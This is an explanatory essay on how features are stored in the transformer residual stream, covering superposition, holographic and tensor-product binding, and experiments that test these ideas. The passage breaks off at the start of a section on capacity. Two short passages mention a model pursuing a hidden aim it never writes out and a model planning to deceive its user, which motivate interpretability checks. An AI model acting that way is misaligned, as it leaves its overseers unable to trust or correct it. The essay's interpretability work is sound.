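# Holographic and superposed storage in the transformer residual stream, and how to disentangle it

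## The residual stream and what it means to store something in it

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of usually a few thousand numbers, which its layers update one after another. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Any information the model computes about a passage to predict the next word, such as the passage's language or topic, passes through these vectors, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading the raw numbers.

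The model may store more items than the residual stream vector has entries, so that the items overlap (superposition), or it may spread each item over the whole vector, as a hologram spreads an image over its plate. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, want to undo this mixing so that they can read and test each part separately. How much mixing they have to undo depends on what it means to "store" something in the stream, which depends on how the layers use the stream.

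### How layers read and write

The model looks each token up in a table that holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. This vector, the embedding, is the stream's starting value at that position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block brings in information from the streams of other tokens, in practice earlier ones. The MLP block transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the effect of layer *i* at one token as

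*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *r* is the stream, *a* the output of the attention block and *m* the output of the MLP block. Neither block overwrites anything; each adds a vector to what is there. After *i* layers the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, and at the end one more matrix turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A block "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by multiplying its result by another such matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream itself does no computation. Each row of a reading matrix holds one weight for each entry of the stream. The block multiplies each entry by its weight and sums the products to get a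 single number, the projection of the stream onto that row. The block receives only these projections.

The sum therefore does not record where each contribution came from. If the embedding puts 3 units along some direction and the MLP block of layer 5 adds −1 along the same direction, layer 6 receives 2, just as if one earlier block had written 2. A contribution also stays in the sum until a later block cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues found that some units in MLP blocks have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, which hints at such cancellation.

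Unlike the layers, a researcher can record each block's output separately. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the researcher can work out how much of what layer 20 reads came from layer 5. This separates the stream only by origin, and each block's output is itself a blend of many things. A single MLP block typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a fifty-layer model, about a hundred times as many units as dimensions have written to the stream. This is one reason to expect overlap in what they write.

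Some recent designs do not rely on a single sum. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "attention residuals", with which a layer can retrieve earlier outputs individually and weight them by content. Hyper-connections replace the one stream with several parallel streams that exchange information; the language model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) has four. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to these models.

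### Features, directions, coordinates and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried three working versions without committing themselves to any. A direction is a fixed vector in the stream's space. The simplest account of storage, the linear representation hypothesis, joins the two by giving every feature a direction of its own and treating the stream as a weighted sum:

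*r* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + *x*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction of feature 1 and *x*₁ is its value, or how strongly the feature is present. The value can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text, since only the step from the values to the vector has to be linear.

A coordinate is one of the few thousand numbers in the stream, while an MLP neuron is one entry of a longer vector computed inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the stream by a matrix to get this longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as French text and mentions of dogs.

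### Why neurons mean more than coordinates

The stream's coordinates are close to arbitrary. For any rotation matrix *R*, we can multiply the embeddings and every writing matrix by *R*, and replace every reading matrix *A* with *AR*ᵀ. The stream *r* then becomes *Rr*, and a block receives *AR*ᵀ*Rr*, which equals *Ar* because *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity. The new model gives the same output on every text, even though the stream's coordinates have changed. A set of axes that the architecture does not single out is called a non-privileged basis.

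Rotating an MLP block's neurons changes the result because the block's nonlinearity acts along particular axes. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This dependence on the axes encourages features to line up with them, though Elhage and colleagues stress that they need not.

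Arora and colleagues measured the difference in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour when all other components are held at their average values. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, though only one matrix multiplication separates the two. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the MLP nonlinearity explains the gap.

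The rotation argument leaves out some details of real models. A block normalises the stream before reading it, dividing the vector by its size. The older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both of these operations depend on the axes. In trained models, a few "outlier" coordinates also hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large one would spread thinly over all the coordinates and would not produce these outliers.

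Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, searched for the cause of outlier coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. Taking the axis-dependent operations out of the normalisation did not remove them. To test whether rounding error was the cause, they multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of the trained model, which then performed almost exactly as before. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the blocks also learned equally well. They were left suspecting Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), because it gives each weight its own step size, but they did not prove it was the cause.

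Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, on a model with 12 million parameters. They tracked excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a bell curve. It rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent, although the model trained without Adam needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. For a model of that size, this is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis. Adam also benefits from the existing axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that it trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameters. This is compatible with the earlier result from Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who rotated the signals passing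 between blocks but left the weights in their own axes.

Other optimisers may leave fewer traces. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam, RMSProp and Lion depend on the choice of axes, while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo do not. Singh's experiments cover matrix problems and the inside of attention heads, so they do not show what happens in the residual stream. Kimi K2, a large open model, was trained with a variant of Muon. But according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers who use Muon usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly into the stream.

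Adam probably explains why the outliers fall on individual coordinates, but why they arise at all is a separate question. Many are "massive activations", which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as near-constant extreme values at fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on punctuation-like delimiters. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports coordinates that stay large on most tokens, even in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and connects them with normalisation. One huge entry raises the divisor, which shrinks everything else the next block receives. The outliers are also hard to remove. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when researchers gave small models a separate, protected channel for the answer, the outlier reappeared inside that channel.

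We can learn little about the text from massive activations, because they sit in the same few coordinates largely regardless of the input, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes, and their values are nearly constant. The rest of the stream's content can lie along any direction.

### Three ways to store features in a plane

A two-dimensional example is enough to show what mixed-looking coordinates can mean, and its numbers are easy to follow by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses similar two-dimensional pictures.

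**Each coordinate can represent one feature.** For example, let "is in French" have the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" the direction (0, 1). A French text gives the vector (1, 0), an English text about a dog gives (0, 1), and a French text about a dog gives (1, 1).

If two perpendicular feature directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, "French" lies along (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" along (−0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate now rises for both French and dogs, while the first rises for French and falls for dogs, so each coordinate looks mixed when inspected on its own. A French text about a dog has the vector (0, 1.41), whose first coordinate is zero even though both features are present. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so projecting this vector onto the French direction gives 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1, the correct value, with no contribution from the dog feature. Rotating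 back by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate again.

**Three features in two dimensions.** A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so adding a third feature, "is a question", makes some overlap unavoidable. The most even arrangement spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart. If only "French" is active, with value 1, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are interference, which is the error an active feature causes in the readings of others because their directions overlap. If features never take negative values, a ReLU removes this error completely. If "French" and "dog" are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU corrects the third to 0 but leaves the first two at half their true values. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), which is also the vector for a text with none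 of the features, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

The last arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. It then counts as superposition, in which more features than dimensions are stored along overlapping directions and can still be read within a stated error. If the features cannot be recovered, information has been lost, and Shi and colleagues exclude this case from their definition.

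Distributed storage is a wider notion, in which each item is spread over many coordinates whether or not the items overlap. The rotated pair is therefore distributed but not in superposition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets that rotated case aside as trivial and uses coloured shapes to distinguish two others. A network could represent a red circle by activating a "red" neuron and a "circle" neuron, which spreads the object over two units while each unit keeps one meaning. Or it could give every coloured shape its own pattern across four neurons, as four binary digits can label sixteen things. The four-neuron code uses fewer neurons, but a simple linear readout can no longer pick out most colours or shapes. Both codes have been called "distributed", although only the four-neuron code involves superposition.

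Mixed coordinates, which respond to several features, therefore do not prove superposition. In the plane, both the rotated pair and the crowded trio produce them. The axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, so we should expect mixed coordinates there even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction. The evidence has to come from the number of feature directions and the angles between them, which rotation does not change. Polysemantic neurons are somewhat better evidence, because the nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, but they are not conclusive either. A network can compute the product *xy* as ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, and a neuron that tracks *x* + *y* in that computation responds to both quantities even if the network stores no more features than it has neurons.

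### The disentangling question

All of this is simple when the directions are known in advance, but in a trained model nobody knows what they are or how many there are. Disentangling means separating a representation into parts that can be understood one at a time. It is an open question whether researchers can separate the stream into parts that the model itself uses, and whether they need to do so to understand the model.

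Decomposing the residual stream is difficult because, when there are more candidate directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. A method can therefore reconstruct the vector accurately from directions that play no role in the model's computation. The most popular method, the sparse autoencoder, looks for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Showing that the model uses the directions the autoencoder finds requires separate evidence.

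Elhage and colleagues argue that reverse engineering a model requires separating it into parts, because nobody can hold a whole model in mind at once. Olah adds that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so describing independent features is manageable but listing their combinations is not. Both are good arguments for needing parts of some kind, but neither shows that the parts must come from the stored vector. Arora and colleagues used only MLP neurons, with no learned dictionary of directions, to trace how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, though they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

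A model can take reasoning steps that it never puts into words, so its written answers may not reveal a hidden aim. If the aim leaves a trace in the residual stream, someone checking for it needs to know which direction to read and how to tell a real signal there from interference.

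## Stating the holographic hypothesis so that it can be tested

A weighted sum of feature directions records which features are present, but not how they relate to each other. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "cats chase dogs". If its vector is the sum of one direction per word, "dogs chase cats" has the same vector, because addition ignores order. Language models can tell such sentences apart, so they must store more than a bag of words. Anyone checking a model for hidden aims also needs this extra information. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and only the roles differ.

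According to the holographic hypothesis, the residual stream stores pairings, such as "cats" with "the one chasing", on top of one another in a single vector, with each pairing spread over the whole vector, and a later layer retrieves an item by applying the right key. People also use "holographic" more loosely, for any memory in which items have no fixed place. That looser claim describes only distributed storage, and it is almost certainly true because the stream's axes are mostly arbitrary. The claim about keys is the one worth testing, and stating it requires a little mathematics.

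### The hologram as a model of memory

A photograph uses a lens to send each point of a scene to one point of the film. A hologram uses a laser beam split in two. One half, the reference beam, goes straight to a photographic plate, and the other half reflects off the object first. The two waves strengthen each other in some places on the plate and cancel in others, and the plate records this interference pattern, which looks like a mass of fine dots. When the reference beam later shines through the plate, it recreates the object's light, and with it the image, on the other side.

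We can see why by writing *O* for the object's light and *R* for the reference beam at one point of the plate. Both are complex numbers, which hold a wave's strength and its phase (how far along its cycle it is). The plate records the brightness of their sum:

|*O* + *R*|² = |*O*|² + |*R*|² + *O*R̄ + Ō*R*

The bar marks the same wave with its phase reversed. Shining *R* through the plate multiplies every term by *R*, and the third term becomes *O*|*R*|², which is the object's wave scaled by a constant. The other terms send light in other directions. In effect, the plate has stored the object's wave multiplied by a key, and the same key recovers it.

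Light from each point of the object reaches the whole plate, so a broken-off piece still shows the whole object, only less sharply. One plate can also hold several images if each is recorded with a reference beam of a different angle or colour. Benzon's *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?* starts from these two properties, which interested brain researchers long before language models existed.

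The neuroscientist Karl Pribram argued in the 1960s that memory is holographic, with each memory carried by many neurons and each neuron taking part in many memories. The idea appealed partly because it fit earlier experiments in which rats forgot a maze roughly in proportion to how much cortex they lost, largely regardless of which part. In 1975, Miriam Yevick stressed that access is fast, because the beam lights the whole holographic plate at once and so searches the entire memory in a single sweep.

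John Hopfield's 1982 network is similar but uses no optics. Its units take the values +1 and −1, and storing a pattern *x* means adding *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ to the weight between units *i* and *j*, for every pair of units, so all patterns share the same weights. If we start the units at a partial or damaged copy of a stored pattern and repeatedly update each one to the sign of its weighted input, the network usually settles into the complete pattern, provided it stores few enough patterns. But Hopfield's network stores its memories in the weights, and its units represent only one at a time, whereas a holographic residual stream would have to hold many items in its activations at once.

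### Binding by convolution

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, introduced in 1991, hold many items at once. They describe a structure as a set of roles and fillers. In "cats chase dogs", "subject" is a role and "cats" is its filler. Roles and fillers are all vectors of the same length. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) sets out the operations of Plate's scheme, which it uses in a puzzle solver.

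To bind a role *r* to a filler *f*, we take their circular convolution:

(*r* ⊛ *f*)ₖ = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *f*ₖ₋ⱼ

Positions count from 0 and wrap round at the end, so the result is no longer than its inputs. An equivalent recipe is to take the Fourier transform of both vectors, multiply the transforms entry by entry, and transform back. Binding is therefore a multiplication of waves, as on the holographic plate. To store several pairs, we add them into a single vector, the trace. To retrieve a filler, we correlate the trace *t* with its role:

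(*r* ⋆ *t*)ₖ = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *t*ₖ₊ⱼ

This returns the filler plus some noise. A clean-up step then compares the noisy vector with a list of known fillers and picks the one with the largest dot product.

Four-entry vectors are enough to see this work. Convolving with the role (0, 1, 0, 0) shifts a filler one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, and convolving with (0, 0, 1, 0) shifts it two places. Let the fillers be (1, 1, −1, −1) for the first role and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the second. The first pair becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1) and the second becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), which looks just as it did before because the pattern repeats every two places. The trace is their sum:

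(−1, 1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (0, 0, 2, −2)

Neither filler is visible in the trace, but each can be recovered with its own key. To find the first role's filler, we shift the trace one place to the left and get (0, 2, −2, 0). Its dot products with the two fillers are 4 and −4, so the clean-up step correctly picks (1, 1, −1, −1). To find the second role's filler, we shift the trace two places to the left and get (2, −2, 0, 0). Its dot products with the fillers are 0 and 4, so the clean-up step correctly picks (1, −1, 1, −1).

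The retrieved vector (0, 2, −2, 0) is the sum of the right filler, (1, 1, −1, −1), and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is the other filler shifted by the wrong amount. This second term is interference, of the same kind that overlapping directions produce. In four dimensions it is as large as the signal. In thousands of dimensions it points in a roughly random direction and adds little to any one dot product, until too many pairs share the trace.

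Binding makes the trace depend on which filler is in which role. If we exchange the fillers, putting (1, −1, 1, −1) in the first role and (1, 1, −1, −1) in the second, the trace changes from (0, 0, 2, −2) to (−2, 0, 0, 2). Adding the fillers without binding them would give (2, 0, 0, −2) both times.

Each role in this example contains a single 1, which keeps the arithmetic easy but is unusual. Plate's roles are random vectors. Convolving a filler with one adds up all possible shifts of the filler, each weighted by an entry of the role, so every entry of the trace depends on every entry of every filler. Retrieval then becomes approximate even for a single pair. Correlating *r* ⊛ *f* with *r* gives (*r* ⋆ *r*) ⊛ *f*. For a random role with many entries and norm 1, *r* ⋆ *r* is close to (1, 0, 0, …), and convolving a filler with that vector leaves it unchanged. Role and filler are also interchangeable,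 since correlating the trace with the filler returns the role.

Plate's scheme belongs to a family known as vector-symbolic architectures, or hyperdimensional computing. These schemes use random vectors, binding, addition and clean-up, and differ mainly in how they bind. One common method binds vectors of 1s and −1s by multiplying them entry by entry. Multiplying by the same key again undoes the binding, since (−1)² = 1.

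### Binding without compression

Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, bind by keeping every product of an entry of the filler with an entry of the role. The result is a table instead of a vector. In our example, each pair gives a four-by-four table, and the sum of the two tables has the first filler in its second column, the second filler in its third column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this table by the first role returns (1, 1, −1, −1) exactly, with no noise and no need for a clean-up step. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the general rule. For roles *r*₁, *r*₂, … that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), there are unbinding vectors *u*₁, *u*₂, … such that *r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ is 1 when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise, and then

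(*f*₁*r*₁ᵀ + *f*₂*r*₂ᵀ + …) *u*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ

However, our table is larger than the trace, with 16 numbers instead of 4. Fillers and roles of a thousand entries each would need a table of a million numbers.

Plate's trace is a compressed version of Smolensky's table. If we add up the table's entries along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, we get the trace, which is 0, 0, 2 and −2. This compression is a linear map, and it turns an exact memory into an approximate one. When researchers fit tensor products to a language model, they usually allow a learned linear map *W* and a constant vector *b*, so that the fitted vector is *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*, where ⊗ stands for the table of products. Convolution is one of the maps that *W* can represent, so a good fit is equally compatible with a hologram and with a table that the model has only rotated and stretched.

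### Claims about weights and claims about activations

Benzon compares the 175 billion weights behind ChatGPT to a holographic plate. In this account, training superposes all the training texts on the plate, and a prompt acts as the reference beam. The whole memory takes part in producing each piece of output, which Benzon compares to Yevick's single sweep. The post, which Benzon calls "quick and dirty notes", offers no experiment. Benzon treats the comparison as a metaphor for now but expects it to become more than that. The closest mathematical model is Hopfield's network, which also stores memories in its weights. Even if Benzon is right, this would not establish whether the residual stream is holographic, because a model could superpose all its training texts in its weights and still write each stream vector as a list of separate features.

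*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention, which operates on activations, as a soft form of unbinding. For each token, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query *q* with every available key *k*ⱼ and returns an average of the values *v*ⱼ, giving the most weight to those with the best-matching keys. The paper treats keys as roles, values as fillers, and the residual stream, which adds up the heads' outputs, as the superposition. It is a conceptual synthesis without experiments. It acknowledges that attention approximates unbinding well only if the keys are nearly perpendicular and the head attends to few tokens, whereas real keys overlap, many heads attend broadly, and one head often does several jobs.

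There is a further difficulty. An attention head keeps the key and value of every token in separate places, so it looks up the filler in a list and does not have to extract it from one crowded vector. Suppose the head weighted each value by the plain dot product of query and key. Its output would be

Σⱼ (*q* · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ = (Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ) *q*

and the bracket on the right is exactly Smolensky's table, with keys as roles. But standard attention first passes the dot products through an exponential function and rescales them to sum to 1, and the identity no longer holds. What remains is a good account of how models fetch information from other tokens, and rather weak evidence about how a single stream vector stores it.

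*Hypertokens* (Augeri, 2025) proposes a way to exploit hypothesized holographic storage. It treats a model's activations as a radio channel that spreads each message over many frequencies, and it inserts rare symbols into the prompt, arranged as an error-correcting code, to recover the message. Augeri reports that recall at least doubles and false activations fall by 65%, but does not give the models, datasets or baselines behind these figures, and leaves details of the implementation to a final paper. Better recall would not establish the mechanism, because distinctive labels in a prompt are easy for attention to match, which could improve recall with or without holographic storage.

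In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on the weights of the smallest GPT-2. They found that its word embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors that make up its attention and MLP output matrices. They then tried to rebuild the input weights of MLP neurons by adding up word embeddings and attention outputs. For more than 80% of the neurons in the first layer, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real weights (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). One neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with a sum of the embeddings of first names such as Chris, Kevin and Jeff.

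This is decent evidence that GPT-2 adds nearly perpendicular vectors together. The evidence for binding is weaker, because Knittel and colleagues count multiplication by any suitable matrix as binding, and every transformer multiplies by matrices. They grant that "building a new vector from separate inputs" describes the same step equally well. They also call their findings preliminary and limited to one small model.

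In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) used keys to retrieve paired items from a vector space they designed themselves. They gave models analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" and trained a neural network to turn the models' activations into a vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. The training target was "Denmark" times "krone" plus "Mexico" times "peso", built from random vectors for 2,996 concepts. Multiplying the network's output by one concept's vector then uncovers its partner. The method can show that the residual stream contains the information, but the training target supplies the binding. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that this one-way translation rules out causal validation, though they also tried a two-way version for steering a model's text.

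### Deleting coordinates

The obvious test is to delete random coordinates of the stream. If storage is holographic, all the stored items should fade together and none should disappear on its own. In our example, setting the third entry of the trace to zero leaves (0, 0, 0, −2). Each role still retrieves the right filler, but both winning scores drop from 4 to 2.

Plain addition behaves in the same way. The unbound sum of the two fillers is (2, 0, 0, −2), which scores 4 with each of them. Setting its last entry to zero leaves (2, 0, 0, 0), which scores 2 with each. The reading also fades when the directions don't overlap. In the earlier example, where the "French" direction was (0.71, 0.71) and perpendicular to the "dog" direction, setting either coordinate of a French text to zero would have cut the reading from 1 to 0.5. In general, if a direction has its weight spread evenly over many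 coordinates and we keep a random 70% of them, the reading falls to about 70% of its value. Any distributed code fades like this, so deletion can distinguish distributed storage from one-coordinate-per-item storage, but not one kind of distributed storage from another.

The table compares three ways of storing a role with its filler. All three pass the deletion test if their directions are well spread, so only the other columns distinguish them.

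| How the vector stores a pair | Delete random coordinates | Swap two fillers | Retrieve a filler with its role | Predict a pair never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role direction plus filler direction | Items fade together | Vector stays the same | Fails | Works |
| A separate direction for every pair | Items fade together | Vector changes | Works | Fails |
| Product of role and filler | Items fade together | Vector changes | Works | Works |

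No published study seems to have deleted random stream coordinates in a trained transformer and compared how different items degrade. Anyone who tries will have to treat the massive activations separately, because they affect normalisation.

The closest experiment is a control in the study by Dawlah and colleagues, who worked with Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. They removed ten random directions from the stream at one layer and one token, then measured how far the model's margin fell on two kinds of question: who did what to whom, and which person fits a professional description. In five of six combinations of model and token position, the two drops differed by less than 0.01. In the sixth they differed by 0.10, but there the two kinds of question were not equally hard before the removal. If storage is holographic, the margin should fall equally on both kinds, but the same is true of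 any distributed code. The removal may also have had no effect on either kind, since ten directions are only 0.2% of the 5,120 in Qwen's stream.

Removing ten chosen directions could do much more damage than removing random ones. Dawlah and colleagues chose the most active directions among those that make the model more likely to say particular words. Removing them at the token naming the person in question cut Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on the role questions from 99% to 74%. The difference between the two losses was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for the random directions. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. For Gemma-3-27B-IT at least, the damage depends a good deal on which directions are removed, not just how many.

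### Sums and products

Suppose a pair contributes a fixed direction for its role plus a fixed direction for its filler. Writing *h*(*r*, *f*) for the contribution of a pair, we then have

*h*(*r*₁, *f*₁) + *h*(*r*₂, *f*₂) − *h*(*r*₁, *f*₂) − *h*(*r*₂, *f*₁) = 0

because each direction appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The left side is the vector of a sentence minus the vector of the same sentence with its fillers exchanged. In the convolution example it comes to (2, 0, 2, −4), so the sum of fixed directions fails and we need a term that depends on role and filler jointly.

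McCoy and colleagues carried out a version of this test. They trained small networks of several kinds, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the equation *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b* to the networks' internal vectors, replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones, and counted how often the networks still produced exactly the right output. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the average success rate was at least 97% for every architecture and task. When all letters had the same role, which reduces the equation to a plain sum of letters, the fit was poor every time. This was not a defect of the method, because the plain sum did well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

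The size of the equation does not explain its success either. Defining each letter's role as its pair of neighbours gives 729 roles, compared with 21 for position, and many more parameters, yet it always did worse.

The same holds, with some loss, in seven large language models. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to write out a sentence from the single residual stream vector at its full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, including about who helped whom, even when they gave it the fitted vector instead. A sum of fixed role and filler directions could not achieve this. A decoder trained from scratch does not show what the language model itself uses, so they also replaced the input vectors of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with fitted ones at every layer while it did arithmetic, logic, coding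 and grammar tasks. The model's behaviour stayed largely the same. When they edited the representation to move "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, the model responded as if the lawyer, and not the doctor, had been the clever one.

Still, a tensor product can fit well even if the model does not use products. A model might have one direction for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and a large enough tensor product can imitate that. For example, Zhang and McCoy fitted sentences with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, which makes 159 possible pairs. In their editing experiments, the fillers had 128 entries and the roles 4, so the table had 512 numbers, which is enough for *W* to map each of the 159 pairs to any vector. Such a fit does show that the sentence's vector is close to a sum with one term per pair, which is a weaker but still informative result.

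New combinations provide a stronger test. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and it also worked on sentences in which it did. If each pair of word and role had its own unrelated direction, the fitted sentences would have provided no information about the new pair. They add that a model would need far too many directions to have one for every word in every position. Together with the failure of plain sums, this is good evidence that these models build their pairs from shared parts, with role and filler combining multiplicatively. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the finished vectors and do not claim that the networks actually compute tensor products. Their account also depends on the researcher guessing the right roles in advance.

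To study roles, Dawlah and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read one labelled property from a vector, to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or acted upon. Within a single pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, a linear probe at the end of the sentence was about 98% accurate in all three models. If "acting" had its own fixed direction, that probe should also work for a driver and a passenger. If the model stores a product of person and role, the probe might not work for them, because swapping the two roles changes the vector by (*f*₁ − *f*₂) ⊗ (*r*₁ − *r*₂), which depends on the people.

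Transfer to new pairs was weak. At the token naming the person, accuracy was between 59% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. At the end of the sentence it fell to 28%, far below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to their set-up. I don't think the weak transfer strongly supports products, because a probe restricted to a small random part of Qwen's stream transferred better (71%) than one given the whole stream (59%). The probe on the whole stream had probably learned details of its training pairs.

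Their quadratic probe would be a more direct test, since it multiplies coordinates and can detect a product that a linear probe misses. It scored 52% for Qwen and 45% for Gemma-3-12B on the small part of the stream made of word-promoting directions, so a hidden product does not explain why role was hard to read there.

### Retrieving with the key

If the stream stores information holographically, applying a key should also retrieve the item bound to it, and several groups have tested this on trained transformers. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to the stream at the full stop, which captured over 60% of the variation in three language models. They then used the fit to build a readout without training it on the task, by inverting *W*, applying the unbinding vector for a role such as "subject", and comparing the result with the list of fillers. This readout largely matched the accuracy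 of ordinary trained probes, including at the places in their smaller networks where those probes did badly. They also used the fit to predict how the stream would change if the sentence had a different subject. Editing the stream to match the prediction had almost the same effect on three models' answers as copying in real activations, with correlations above 0.999.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows why successful retrieval is not enough evidence of product structure. They studied a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its stream encodes whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that turns the stream into a small table and reads a square's state by unbinding with that square's vector.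 It was 99% accurate. The probe again reached 99% on fake activations with no product structure, made by assigning a random vector to each of the 192 combinations of square and state and adding up the 64 that applied. The stream has 512 dimensions, so the 192 random vectors are linearly independent, and a linear map can turn them into the products the probe requires.

The arrangement of the squares' vectors did separate the real model from the fake. In the real model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the probe's space were neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the fake activations. The probe also used fewer parameters than separate directions for all 192 combinations would need. A generic compression of those directions to the same size reached only 85% accuracy,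 so the combinations evidently share structure. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model performs tensor products, or even uses the parts they found.

None of these experiments tried Plate's operation on the stream. Dhayalkar proposes fitting convolutions and permutations to attention heads, and measuring how retrieval worsens as the number of bound pairs grows, but has not reported results for either. The second measurement would be particularly useful because it could distinguish a hologram from an uncompressed table. Each additional pair adds noise to all the others in a hologram, but not in a table. Zhang and McCoy's table has only 512 numbers and the stream has several thousand, so a model does not need to compress sentences with three pairs.

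When the sentences varied in structure, including passives and subordinate clauses, McCoy and colleagues' decoders were no longer perfect, but they typically still recovered the exact wording more than half the time. The decoders did better, often by a large margin, when given the fitted vectors instead of the real ones, which suggests that the real vectors have a product structure plus noise. Interference between pairs would produce such noise, but so would unrelated information stored at the same token, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

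## Working out how many features the stream can hold

A stream vector has plenty of room in principle. With 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, it holds 65,536 bits, while specifying which 100 of 40,960 possible features are active takes only about 1,000. Recovering the features is difficult because the active ones interfere with each other. Capacity therefore depends on the amount of interference and on the reader, the procedure that estimates the features' values from the vector.

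Papers on capacity usually write the weighted sum of feature directions as

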